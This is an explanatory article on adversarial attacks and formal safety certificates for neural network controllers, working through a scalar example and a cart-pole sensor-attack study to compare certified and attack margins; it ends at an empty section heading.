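# Adversarial attacks on neural controllers as a test of certified safety margins

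## Neural controllers, certificates and attacks

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical or simulated system, which control engineers call the plant. It takes a measurement, such as the tilt of a pendulum or a car's distance from the edge of its lane, and outputs a control input, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, the controller is usually called a policy. Researchers have built neural controllers for autonomous vehicles, robot manipulators and power grids, largely because a network can represent control laws for complicated nonlinear plants.

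A neural controller that performs well in tests may still be unsafe, because it may later meet a disturbance that the tests did not include. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore call for formal verification wherever a failure would endanger people. Formal verification produces a certificate, which is a proof that the system stays safe or stable for every disturbance up to some size. An adversarial attack is a computer search for a disturbance or starting state that disproves such a claim. A valid proof rules out a successful attack on the same claim, but there is usually a gap between the largest disturbance proved harmless and the smallest found harmful, and it is unknown whether disturbances in that gap are harmful.

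### The closed loop and its disturbances

The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the plant's state and the new state becomes the controller's next input. An error by the controller therefore affects its later inputs, whereas a network that mislabels a photograph does not change the next photograph it receives.

A loop with a single number as its state is enough to show how certificates and attacks work. Let the plant be

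x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance. Left alone, the state grows by 20 per cent at each step. The controller is u = −clip(x, −1, 1): it pushes back with a force equal to x, but never with a force larger than 1. This is a very small neural network. Its building block is the ReLU, the function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and two of them suffice: u = 1 − ReLU(x+1) + ReLU(x−1).

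The controller and plant together form the closed loop. When x is between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.2x + w, so the controller removes most of any deviation. Beyond that range the controller is at its limit, and the next state is 1.2x − 1 + w for x above 1 and 1.2x + 1 + w for x below −1. The run starts at x = 0, and the safety property is that the state never leaves the safe set |x| ≤ 2.

That property is true or false only for a given disturbance set, which specifies which disturbances the attacker or the environment may apply, how large they may be and where they enter. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) describes such disturbances in a general form. In its model, one signal w can act on the plant's state, on the measurement that the network receives, or on both, and two matrices set how strongly it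 acts on each. A separate block represents errors in the model of the plant, such as a wrong physical parameter. The limit on w applies at each time step, so the disturbance can continue indefinitely.

There are three usual points of entry:

- At the sensor, the attacker adds an error to what the controller reads while the plant itself evolves normally. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses this model, with a limit on the change to each coordinate in its raw units. A limit of 0.1 then means one thing for an angle and another for a distance, and limits from different systems are not comparable.
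- At the actuator, the controller computes the right command and something alters it on the way to the plant. *ASGARD* (2026), a work on protecting drones, covers attacks of this kind, some of which disturb each step independently while others plan over several steps.
- In the plant, a force pushes the state or a parameter shifts. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these dynamics attacks.

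The size of attack that a loop tolerates can depend heavily on where the attack enters. In the scalar loop, a disturbance added to the command u has the same effect as w because the two add. A sensor error δ changes the command to −clip(x + δ, −1, 1), whose magnitude still cannot exceed 1. The loop tolerates sensor errors up to 1.6. With a constant error of −1.6, the state approaches 2 without passing it, and with −1.7 it reaches 2.08 at the third step. With the same controller and safe set, the limit for a disturbance in the plant is 0.8, half as much.

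### Margins and the gap

The size limit is ε, so the disturbance set contains every sequence with |w(t)| ≤ ε. Raising ε only adds sequences, so if the property holds at one value of ε, it holds at all smaller ones. The property therefore holds below a single threshold, the true margin, and fails above it.

The certified margin is the largest ε for which someone has proved the property. It cannot exceed the true margin, because a correct proof at ε means the property holds there. The attack margin is the smallest ε at which someone has found a disturbance that breaks the property. It cannot be below the true margin, because one violation makes the property false. The true margin therefore lies between the two, and the distance between them is the gap. The same reasoning applies to regions when the claim concerns starting states. The certified margin is then the largest region that a proof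 covers, and the attack margin is the largest region in which the attack finds no violation.

This bracketing first became familiar with image classifiers. Cullen, Liu and Montague (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, describe a certificate as a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, and an attack that minimises its own size as an upper bound on the same distance. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show how wide the bracket can be. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that a broad class of fast verification methods could ever give. The upper bound from an attack was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified lower bound, across different networks, training methods and two image datasets. Those figures concern single classifications and methods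 that make one pass without subdividing the problem, so the ratios do not carry over to control, but they show that a large gap can persist after extensive work on the proof side.

All this holds only if both margins concern the same property of the same model, and a mismatch is most likely in the time horizon. A proof that the state stays safe for eight steps might hold at a larger ε than the smallest ε at which a twenty-step attack succeeds. The certified margin would then exceed the attack margin without any error, because the proof covers only the first eight steps.

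### Invariant sets

A finite proof usually covers a never-ending disturbance by means of an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) defines such a set by a single step. From every state in the set, under every allowed disturbance, the next state must also be in the set. The same condition then applies at each later step, so the state never leaves. For a safety proof, the set must also contain the starting state and lie inside the safe set.

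In the scalar loop, the natural first candidate for an invariant set is the safe set itself, |x| ≤ 2. The next state is largest when x = 2 and w = ε, where it equals 1.4 + ε. This is at most 2 when ε ≤ 0.6, and by symmetry the lower end gives the same condition. Invariance of |x| ≤ 2 therefore certifies a margin of 0.6.

The smaller set |x| ≤ 1 certifies larger disturbances. Inside it, the next state is at most 0.2 + ε, so the state stays in the set for ε up to 0.8. Since the run starts at 0 and this set lies inside the safe set, this proves the original property for every disturbance up to 0.8. A set |x| ≤ c certifies disturbances up to 1 − 0.2c when c is between 1 and 2, and up to 0.8c when c is below 1, so c = 1 is the best choice in this family.

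It is also the best that any method can do. The next state rises with both x and w, so the sequence that pushes the state furthest up is the one that holds w at its upper limit throughout. Hold w at 0.9 and the state goes through 0.9, 1.08, 1.20, 1.34, 1.50, 1.70 and 1.94, and at step 8 it reaches 2.23, outside the safe set. Smaller constants take longer:

| Constant disturbance | First step outside the safe set |
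|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 11 |
| 0.81 | 20 |
| 0.801 | 34 |
| 0.8 | never |

The true margin is exactly 0.8. Any constant above that eventually lifts the state past 1, where the controller is already at its maximum output and the state moves away faster and faster.

Both calculations are exact. The results differ, 0.6 versus 0.8, because the first set is a poor choice. It contains states near the edge that the run never visits, but the proof still has to cover them.

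### Projected gradient descent

In the scalar loop the worst disturbance is obvious. With several state variables and a large network it is not, and an attack has to search. The most common method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which became standard through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used it on image classifiers, but the recipe asks only for a quantity that grows as the violation gets closer and for a gradient of that quantity. It runs as follows:

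1. Pick a starting guess inside the allowed set, usually at random.
2. Compute the gradient, meaning how the quantity changes with each component of the guess.
3. Move every component by a fixed step in the direction that raises the quantity. In the version for limits on each component, only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Project: if a component has left the allowed set, put it back at the nearest allowed value.
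5. Repeat until the quantity stops rising, then start again from another guess.

In the scalar loop with ε = 0.9, suppose the attack chooses eight disturbances to raise x(8), starting with all eight at zero and using a step of 0.3. Every gradient component is positive, so each step raises all eight disturbances by 0.3, and they reach 0.9 after three steps. A fourth step would take them to 1.2, but the projection returns them to 0.9. The result is the failing run described above, with x(8) = 2.23.

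Using the sign of the gradient matters here. At the starting guess, the loop shrinks deviations fivefold per step, so the gradient with respect to the first disturbance is 0.2 to the seventh power, about 0.00001. A search that moved in proportion to the gradient would barely change the early disturbances at first, even though the run cannot fail without them.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, for two reasons. First, the search can get stuck where it starts. Suppose the attack in the example had maximised the square of x(8), so as to catch violations on both sides. At the all-zero guess, x(8) and the gradient of its square are both zero, so the search never moves. Random starting points fix this case. Second, the function that PGD maximises generally has many local maxima, and the search may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times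 on each of several images and found local maxima with very similar values, which is good evidence that PGD is a strong attack on those networks. They also conceded that their searches might have missed isolated, much higher maxima.

The second reason, a short horizon, applies even when the search is perfect. With ε = 0.85 and a horizon of eight steps, PGD finds the best possible sequence, a constant 0.85, on every restart, and the state after eight steps is only 1.56. The property is still false at 0.85, because the same constant drives the state out of the safe set at step 11. With a horizon of eight steps the attack margin cannot fall below about 0.883, and with twenty steps it comes down to about 0.809. Someone who had the eight-step attack and the certificate from |x| ≤ 2 would report a gap from 0.6 to 0.883. The choice of certificate accounts for 0.2 of that gap and the short horizon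 for 0.083, but this split can't be determined from the two margins alone.

PGD can also search over states instead of disturbance sequences. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) start from randomly sampled states, take gradient steps towards the state that most violates a certificate's inequality, and project back onto the training region after each step. This search looks for a flaw in the proof without running the system.

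### Bound propagation and region splitting

Checking that |x| ≤ 2 is invariant required showing only that the next state is at most 2 for every x between −2 and 2 and every allowed w. With two ReLUs, this can be checked by inspection. A network with hundreds of ReLUs has far too many combinations of active and inactive units to list, so a verifier has to bound the next state without checking each one. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved.

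The sound method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through each operation separately. On |x| ≤ 1, its bound is far too loose. The term 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and u lies between −1 and 1, so the method bounds their sum by 2.2 even with no disturbance. This happens because it ignores the relation u = −x and so allows 1.2x and u to have the same sign, when they always oppose each other.

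α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues present, keeps that connection by carrying straight-line bounds in place of ranges. It first works out the range of each ReLU's input. If the input is never negative, the ReLU just passes it on. If the input is never positive, the output is zero. Both cases are exact. Only when the input can have either sign does the verifier have to approximate. With an input z between l < 0 and h > 0, it bounds the ReLU from above by the line that joins its two end points, h(z − l)/(h − l), and from below by a line αz, where the slope α may be anything from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output to the input and picks, for each ReLU, the upper or the lower line according to the sign with which that ReLU enters the formula.

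For the set |x| ≤ 2 the first ReLU has input x + 1, between −1 and 3, and the second has input x − 1, between −3 and 1. Both can have either sign. The next state is

1.2x + 1 − ReLU(x+1) + ReLU(x−1) + w.

To bound it from above, the first ReLU needs its lower line, α(x + 1), because it carries a minus sign. The second needs its upper line, (x + 2)/4. Substituting both gives

next state ≤ (1.45 − α)x + 1.5 − α + w.

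This is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at a corner, x = 2 and w = ε, where it equals 4.4 − 3α + ε. With α = 0 the bound is 4.4 + ε, which is useless. With α = 1 it is 1.4 + ε, which is exact and gives the certified margin of 0.6. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a good value by gradient steps. The α in the verifier's name refers to this search.

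The second remedy for a loose bound is to split the region. We can keep the bad slope α = 0 and cut the interval at x = 0. On the right half, from 0 to 2, the first ReLU is always active, so its bound is exact. The second has the upper line x/2, and the overall bound becomes 0.7x + w, which is at most 1.4 + ε. On the left half, the second ReLU is always off and the bound is 1.2x + 1 + w, which is at most 1 + ε. The cut therefore lowers the bound for the whole interval from 4.4 + ε to 1.4 + ε. Splitting helps because smaller regions have fewer undecided ReLUs, and straight lines fit better over short distances.

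With several state variables, the verifier must also choose which one to cut. It can cut the longest side of the box, or the variable with the largest product of slope and width, where a cut should tighten the bound most. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, though it does not always help. There can be tens of thousands of pieces, which a graphics processor bounds in parallel.

A verifier can also split by ReLU instead of by region, assuming in one branch that a given ReLU is active and in the other that it is off. Fast bound propagation could not use these assumptions until *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added them through extra adjustable multipliers, the β of the name. Once every undecided ReLU has been split, each branch is a linear problem, and the verifier can give a definite yes or no if it has enough time.

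Verifiers for control problems usually run PGD first, because a single violation rules out a proof. If PGD finds nothing, they try one pass of bound propagation. If that doesn't prove the property, they split the problem into smaller pieces and run PGD again on those, until every piece is proved ("verified"), a violation is found ("falsified") or the time limit expires ("unknown").

To prove that a quantity is positive, a verifier computes a lower bound on it. A positive bound proves the claim, but if the bound is negative, the quantity may have either sign, so a result of "unknown" does not imply that the system is unsafe. For example, the interval calculation on |x| ≤ 1 failed even at ε = 0, although the loop is safe up to ε = 0.8.

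### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

An invariant set keeps the state within limits, but it does not bring the state back to its target. The standard tool for that is a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step of the closed loop, like energy draining away. Verifiers often check the slightly stronger condition that V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step. After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so V tends to zero.

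For the scalar loop without disturbance, V(x) = |x| works as a certificate. When |x| ≤ 1, each step cuts V to a fifth of its value. When x > 1, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x as long as x < 5. At x = 5 the controller's force balances the growth and the state stays there. From 5.1 the state moves to 5.12, then 5.144, and keeps growing.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its target. A certificate normally covers only part of it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify that V decreases on a box, then consider a ring around the box wide enough to contain every state outside it that the loop can reach from the box in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V on that ring. Any set of the form V < c, with c below c*, then belongs to the region of attraction. A run that starts in this set cannot enter the ring, because V would have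 to rise to at least c*, and it only decreases. In the scalar example, the true region is |x| < 5, but if the box is |x| < 2, the certified region is slightly smaller than the box. To certify more of the true region, they enlarge the box ring by ring and verify again, without retraining the network.

Since α,β-CROWN works on boxes, Li and colleagues require that at each point in the box, either V is at least some level ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state stays in the box. A condition requiring V to decrease everywhere in the box would often fail unnecessarily. In the scalar loop, V rises on the outer parts of the box |x| ≤ 6, but the weaker condition holds there with ρ = 4.9 and certifies nearly the whole region of attraction.

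Verification is numerically difficult close to the target, because V and its decrease are both almost zero there and a verifier cannot distinguish a tiny decrease from none. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, and acknowledge that the result does not prove convergence to the target itself. Rounding errors can also invalidate any proof that a computer carries out.

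Lyapunov functions can also account for disturbances. In Li and colleagues' version, V after a step may be at most (1 − κ) times V before it, plus an amount that depends on the disturbance and never exceeds ν. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a loop that starts in the set V ≤ ρ never leaves it, because at the edge the (1 − κ) factor lowers V by κρ, which is at least as much as the disturbance can add. With V = |x| this reproduces both earlier results. Without a disturbance, V falls by at least 30 per cent a step on |x| ≤ 2, so ρ = 2 allows a disturbance of up to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. On |x| ≤ 1 it falls by 80 per cent, so ρ = 1 allows up to 0.8.

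### Two kinds of counterexample

With the limit now set at ε = 0.7, another attempt to prove that |x| ≤ 2 is invariant fails. PGD searches over the state and the disturbance together, starting from x = 0.4 and w = 0 with a step of 0.5. The search moves x to 0.9, 1.4, 1.9 and finally 2.0, the edge of the set, and w reaches its limit of 0.7 on the way. From x = 2.0 and w = 0.7, the next state is 2.1, so the inequality fails and a verifier with this certificate as its specification returns "falsified".

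The loop is still safe. Starting from x = 0, with disturbances of at most 0.7, the state cannot exceed 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The inequality fails only for starting points beyond about 1.92 in either direction, and no run from 0 comes close to them. The set |x| ≤ 1 can be used to prove this.

PGD found a counterexample to a certificate here, which is a state, possibly with a disturbance, at which the certificate's inequality fails. A failing trajectory is a run of the closed loop from an allowed start, under allowed disturbances, that violates the property itself, such as the run with w = 0.9 that leaves the safe set at step 8. Only a failing trajectory shows that the loop is unsafe. A counterexample to a certificate shows that this particular proof does not work, and the remedy may be another set, another Lyapunov function or a retrained controller. This is true however powerful the verifier is.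 A verifier with unlimited time would prove that |x| ≤ 2 is not invariant at ε = 0.7, but the loop would be just as safe as before.

The converse does hold. A failing trajectory starts inside any set that could serve as an invariant-set certificate and ends outside it, so it must leave the set at some step, and the state just before that step is a counterexample to the certificate. A single failing trajectory therefore rules out every such certificate. With w = 0.9, the run breaks the invariance of |x| ≤ 1 when it goes from 0.9 to 1.08, and that of |x| ≤ 2 when it goes from 1.94 to 2.23. Whether a step counts as a failing trajectory also depends on the allowed starts. If the run could begin at x = 2, the step from 2 to 2.1 would be one.

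Counterexamples to certificates are still useful because they show where a proof fails and can be used in training. For example, in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) feed them back into training and then run α,β-CROWN. The sign of a barrier function separates a safe set from all other states. Here too, a state that violates the barrier inequality need not lie on any run that fails.

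These counterexamples must not be used to calculate the attack margin. For |x| ≤ 2, they exist at every ε above 0.6, the certified margin. Counting them as successful attacks would therefore give an attack margin of 0.6 and a gap of zero, even though the loop withstands disturbances a third larger.

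## A cart-pole with a disturbed angle sensor

A cart-pole is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. In 2019, Wang and colleagues trained a neural controller for a simulated cart-pole and measured how much error in the pole's angle reading it tolerates. For this one controller, they computed a certificate, designed an attack and ran a long random test. They say they were the first to apply neural network verifiers to a controller in a closed loop under a disturbance that never ends. The peer-reviewed version, *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2020), repeats the main result, a certified margin about five times that of an older method. Researchers have since improved on most parts of the certificate.

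### The loop and the sensor error

The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The controller reads all four every 0.02 seconds and outputs a force. At every step the attacker may add an error of at most ε to the angle reading but cannot change the other three. The safety property is that the true angle never exceeds a chosen limit. The run starts with the cart at rest and the pole upright.

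Some earlier proofs for neural controllers assumed a limit on the disturbance's total energy, the sum of its squared values over all time, instead of on its size at each step. As Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, a disturbance with finite energy in discrete time must fade to zero. These proofs therefore do not cover a sensor that is always wrong by a hundredth of a degree.

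Wang and colleagues trained the controller for two million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network has three layers, with 16 ReLUs in each hidden layer. Many networks that scored perfectly in training lost control when the simulation ran longer. Such a controller fails even without an attack, so it cannot have a certificate that holds for unlimited time. The researchers therefore changed the reward to penalize distance from the upright position and the force used, which produced a more stable controller.

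### The small-gain baseline

The older method, which served as the baseline, comes from robust control theory, the branch of control engineering that deals with disturbances and inaccurate models. It requires a stable plant, and a cart-pole is unstable: in the linearised model, the angle of a falling pole doubles about every nine steps. Wang and colleagues therefore split the controller's output into a linear part and a remainder,

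u = Ky + r(y),

where y is the reading, and count the linear part as belonging to the plant. For K they use either the network's slope at the upright position or the average of two linear bounds that a verifier computes over a region. If K keeps the pole up by itself, the combined plant is stable, and the effect of any single disturbance on it dies away.

With one reading instead of four, the method is short. Past sensor errors and past remainders both affect the present reading, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on how long ago it occurred. Let a be the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for the errors, and b the same sum for the remainders. If the remainder never exceeds γ times the reading, the largest reading Y satisfies

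Y ≤ aε + bγY, and therefore Y ≤ aε/(1 − bγ),

provided that bγ is below 1. The product bγ limits how much a signal can grow on one trip around the loop. If it is below 1, the signal comes back smaller each time and cannot build up, which is why engineers call this a small-gain condition.

The number γ comes from a Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of a function over a region. This slope varies by region, so the method must also check that Y lies inside the region where γ is valid.

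A single slope can describe a controller very badly. Suppose the controller of the scalar loop, u = −clip(x, −1, 1), rounds its output to the nearest multiple of 0.1. While |x| is at most 1, the next state is 0.2x + e + w, where e is the rounding error and never exceeds 0.05 in size. The coefficients are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, so b = 1.25. Just below x = 0.05, however, the controller rounds its command to zero, so the rounding error is as large as x. Therefore γ is at least 1 and bγ is at least 1.25, so the small-gain condition fails for every disturbance, however small.

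### Bounding the network on a set

Wang and colleagues replace the slope with a direct bound on the network's output. They choose a trial bound Y on the readings and let a neural network verifier compute the largest remainder, R, that the network can produce for any reading up to Y. The certificate is complete if

aε + bR ≤ Y.

The proof is by induction on the time step. The first reading is within Y. If all readings up to some step are within Y, then all remainders up to that step are within R, so the inequality implies that the next reading is also within Y.

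In the rounding example, take Y = 1. The remainder is at most 0.05, so the condition is 1.25(ε + 0.05) ≤ 1, which holds for ε up to 0.75. Rounding lowers the certified margin only from 0.8 to 0.75, whereas the small-gain method could not certify anything. The certificate does not show that the state settles at zero. In this example it does not settle, because the rounded command is zero when the state is close to zero, and the state then grows by 20 per cent per step until the controller reacts. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little under a never-ending disturbance, which keeps the state away from zero anyway. They also certified a version of the cart-pole controller with a rounded output.

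Their algorithm finds Y by iteration:

1. Start with a trial bound of zero.
2. Compute the remainder's bound R for the current trial bound.
3. Compute aε + bR. If it exceeds the limit that the user set, stop without a certificate.
4. If it is no larger than the trial bound, stop with a certificate.
5. Otherwise make it the new trial bound, enlarged by one part in a million, and go back to step 2, up to 200 times.

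With ε = 0.5 in the rounding example, the first round gives 0.625. The second gives 0.6875, because the rounding error now counts. The third gives 0.6875 again, which proves that the state never exceeds that value (apart from the tiny enlargement). Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with different values of ε, halving the search interval each time, to find the largest sensor error they could certify for a given angle limit.

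The method cannot do worse than the small-gain condition. If the remainder is at most γ times the reading, then R is at most γY, so any Y that satisfies the small-gain condition also satisfies the new condition.

Wang and colleagues describe the bounds as an invariant set, but the proof covers only runs that start at zero. With several state variables, a run that starts elsewhere within the bounds might leave them, so the proof shows less than the one-step test for invariance would. It is enough here because the pole starts upright.

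### Choosing the sign of each error

The attack uses the same coefficients as the certificate. Ignoring the remainder, the angle at a chosen final step T is a sum,

θ(T) = g(0)w(T) + g(1)w(T−1) + g(2)w(T−2) + …,

where w(t) is the sensor error at step t and g(k) is the effect on the angle of an error made k steps earlier. Each error appears in one term only, so the attacker can choose them one by one. If the coefficient is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, −ε. Every term is then positive, and the angle reaches ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. No other sequence within the limit can do better. Stanford's *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008), a set of lecture notes, gives the same recipe: reverse the response in time and take its signs.

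In the scalar loop of the previous section all the coefficients are positive near zero, so a constant push was the worst disturbance. The worst disturbance for a loop that oscillates is different. Take a loop whose response swings back and forth every six steps and loses 5 per cent of its size per step:

| Steps before the final one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
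| Coefficient | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.86 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Worst error for ε = 1 | +1 | +1 | any | −1 | −1 | any | +1 | +1 |

The worst sequence pushes up for two steps, then down for two, with a step in between that makes no difference. It resonates with the loop's own oscillation, so each push adds to the motion that earlier pushes started. Summed over the whole response, the deviation comes to 13.7. A constant error of 1 produces a long-run deviation of only about 1.05, because the positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel.

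Random errors come little closer to the worst case. If each error is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about half have the wrong sign and partly cancel the rest. The deviation then has a standard deviation of 1.55, so the worst case is almost nine standard deviations from the mean. This gap is wider for responses that take longer to die away, because contributions with the same sign add up in full while random ones mostly cancel.

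Testing with sine waves would come much closer to the worst case. At the resonant frequency, a sine wave of size 1 produces a deviation of up to 11.8 in this loop. The Stanford notes show that the worst-case deviation is at most 2n + 1 times the largest deviation a sine wave can produce, where n is the number of poles. A loop with four state variables has at most four poles, so the factor is at most nine.

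A finite attack can use only part of the response, but a certificate requires the whole infinite sum. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) gives upper and lower bounds on the part a finite calculation leaves out, so an engineer can compute the sum to any accuracy. Wang and colleagues used attacks of 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds.

### Random testing, attack and certificate compared

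Wang and colleagues measure the sensor error and the pole's deviation in units of 0.014 degrees, the largest sensor error for which the baseline's conditions hold. An attack level of 5 therefore means a sensor error of up to 0.07 degrees.

For an angle limit of 50 units, the new certificate covers attack levels up to 5.3, while the baseline covers levels up to 1. When the limit is tight and the attack level is below 1, the two methods give the same answer. Relaxing the limit lets the new certificate cover higher attack levels, but the baseline stays at 1 because its conditions fail above that level. They probably fail because the readings then reach a bend in the network, where the slope of the remainder jumps.

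The results at attack level 5 show how little the random test found:

| At attack level 5 | Units | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation in a million random steps | 5.2 | 0.07 |
| Largest deviation under the designed attack | 31.4 | 0.44 |
| Deviation that the certificate rules out | above 50 | above 0.70 |

The worst possible deviation for this model therefore lies between 31.4 and 50 units. With a limit of 10 units, the random test would have shown no violation in a million steps, although the attack causes a deviation of more than three times that limit.

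More random testing would not have helped much. The standard deviation in the random test was 1.1 units, so the largest value was 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, roughly the maximum expected from a million draws from a normal distribution. A billion draws would reach about six standard deviations, or less than 7 units, while the attack reached 29. The random test estimates how often random noise tips the pole by a given amount, but it gives almost no information about errors that an attacker chooses or about a sensor that vibrates at the loop's resonant frequency.

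Wang and colleagues conclude that simulation cannot establish safety and that a mathematical certificate is necessary. The conclusion is right, but their experiment shows only that testing without any use of the model failed to find the large deviations. Their attack did find them, and it is also a simulation.

At attack levels below 1, the gap between the certificate and the attack is essentially zero, probably because of the network's structure. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and as long as every reading stays on the linear piece around the upright position, the remainder is zero. The certificate and the attack then compute the same sum of absolute coefficients.

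At higher levels the results of the certificate and the attack separate, and both contribute to the gap. The certificate limits only the size of the remainder, so it must allow for the remainder taking the worst sign at every step. But the reading determines the remainder, and the two may partly cancel. The attack ignores the remainder when it chooses the signs, so it may miss worse sequences. If the attack's effect grew in proportion to its size, it would reach the 50-unit limit at a level of about 8, leaving a gap from 5.3 to about 8. The published results do not show how much each contributes to that gap.

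An attack can account for the remainder. For example, projected gradient descent could start from the sign-matched sequence and follow gradients through the network itself. For short runs, an exact search can find the smallest harmful noise. Attacks are also possible without knowing the plant model in advance. Weng et al. (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, learn a model of the plant and then use it to plan the attack. On a cart-pole and three other simulated bodies, this drove controllers into unsafe states much more effectively than attacks that used no model.

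### The sampled slope and the linearised plant

Wang and colleagues knew of no method that gave a tight upper bound on the slope of the remainder, so for the baseline they sampled the slope at many points and took the steepest value. This value can be too low, because the remainder may be steeper between the samples, and they acknowledge that the baseline is therefore not a safety certificate. Any such error favours the baseline, since a valid bound above the sampled value would shrink the baseline's margin and raise the factor of 5.3.

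Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) later computed guaranteed upper bounds of this kind in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They apply linear bound propagation to the network's derivative and can split the region to tighten the bound. With such a bound, the small-gain method would give an actual certificate, although it would still describe the network by a single slope.

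Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement over the baseline to the verifier's better description of the network. Their formulas suggest that the new certificate's separate bound for each of the four readings also contributes. The baseline uses one bound for all four, so the reading that varies most determines it. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

The comparison also simplifies the plant by using the linearised cart-pole, which replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself and drops other nonlinear terms, and it assumes this model is exact. At 0.7 degrees the sine differs from the angle by only about one part in 40,000, so the simplification probably changes the numbers very little. But nobody bounded the neglected terms, so the certificate applies to the linearised model, not to the cart-pole itself. The method's block for errors in the plant model could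 account for these terms, but Wang and colleagues set it to zero here.

They did use the block in a further experiment, which treated the nonlinear cart-pole as unknown. They recorded 30-step episodes with random forces, fitted a linear model to the data, and refitted it to 100 resamples of the data. They took the largest difference between these fits and the original, entry by entry, as the bound on the model's error. With 100 episodes, the certified region was very close to the one for the true linearised model.

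This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Resampling measures how much a fit depends on the particular data. More data reduces that uncertainty but not the difference between a nonlinear plant and its best linear model, so with enough data the error bound could become smaller than the actual error. Wang and colleagues claim only that, empirically, the bound holds with high probability.

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) attaches a definite probability to such a bound. It uses conformal prediction, which derives a bound from the errors in a set of calibration runs. The error in a new run of the same kind exceeds this bound with at most a chosen probability. For a different cart-pole, the bound on the model error was 0.144 for five-second runs, with a failure probability of 5 per cent. A neural controller trained with this bound converged at the guaranteed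 rate in simulations from 100 starting states, while one trained without it did not. The guarantee lasts only five seconds and may fail, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted one that holds forever.

### Later certificates

Several later methods describe the network more precisely than a bound on its total output does. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) bounds each activation function between two lines that are valid near the operating point, then combines these bounds with a Lyapunov function to prove stability and certify part of the region of attraction. An extension allows for unmodelled dynamics and time delays in the plant.

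Another improvement is to bound the controller and the plant together. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) does this in a single computation with CROWN, the bound-propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds. The computation returns a box that must contain the next state. The verifier can then account for how the control input depends on the state, so it need not pair every state with the worst control input in the network's output range. It can cover many steps by repeating the one-step calculation, as that paper does, or by passing bounds through several copies of the loop at once.

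Verification methods also no longer require a linear plant. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) computes sets that contain every state the loop can reach, and allows for measurement noise, disturbances in the plant and polynomial dynamics. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses interval bounds to look for sets that the loop never leaves once inside. These bounds come either from interval arithmetic, which is often loose, or from bounds on the derivatives.

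Smaller boxes reduce the looseness. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) covers a candidate set with boxes and searches for a control input for each box that provably sends the whole box back into the set. Under mild conditions, this test gets as close as desired to the exact one as the boxes shrink. However, the method may choose a new input for every box, so the result concerns what some controller could achieve, whereas Wang and colleagues had to certify the network they had trained.

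*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) models the cart-pole with nonlinear equations and adds friction between the cart and the ground. Its method obtains a larger invariant region than a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard linear controller for such problems. This region cannot be compared with the margin of 0.074 degrees that Wang and colleagues certified, because friction affects the cart's motion and leaves the sensor readings correct.

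*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does include measurement noise, and it reverses the order of work used by Wang and colleagues, who trained a network first and then measured how far it departs from a linear controller. Here the designer first fixes how far the network may depart from a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead using a model of the plant. The designer then makes that controller robust to the permitted departure and outside disturbances combined, and only afterward trains the network to imitate it. Any network that meets the required inequalities inherits the guarantee and needs no further refinement.

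## Exact search for failures in sensing, lane keeping and collision avoidance

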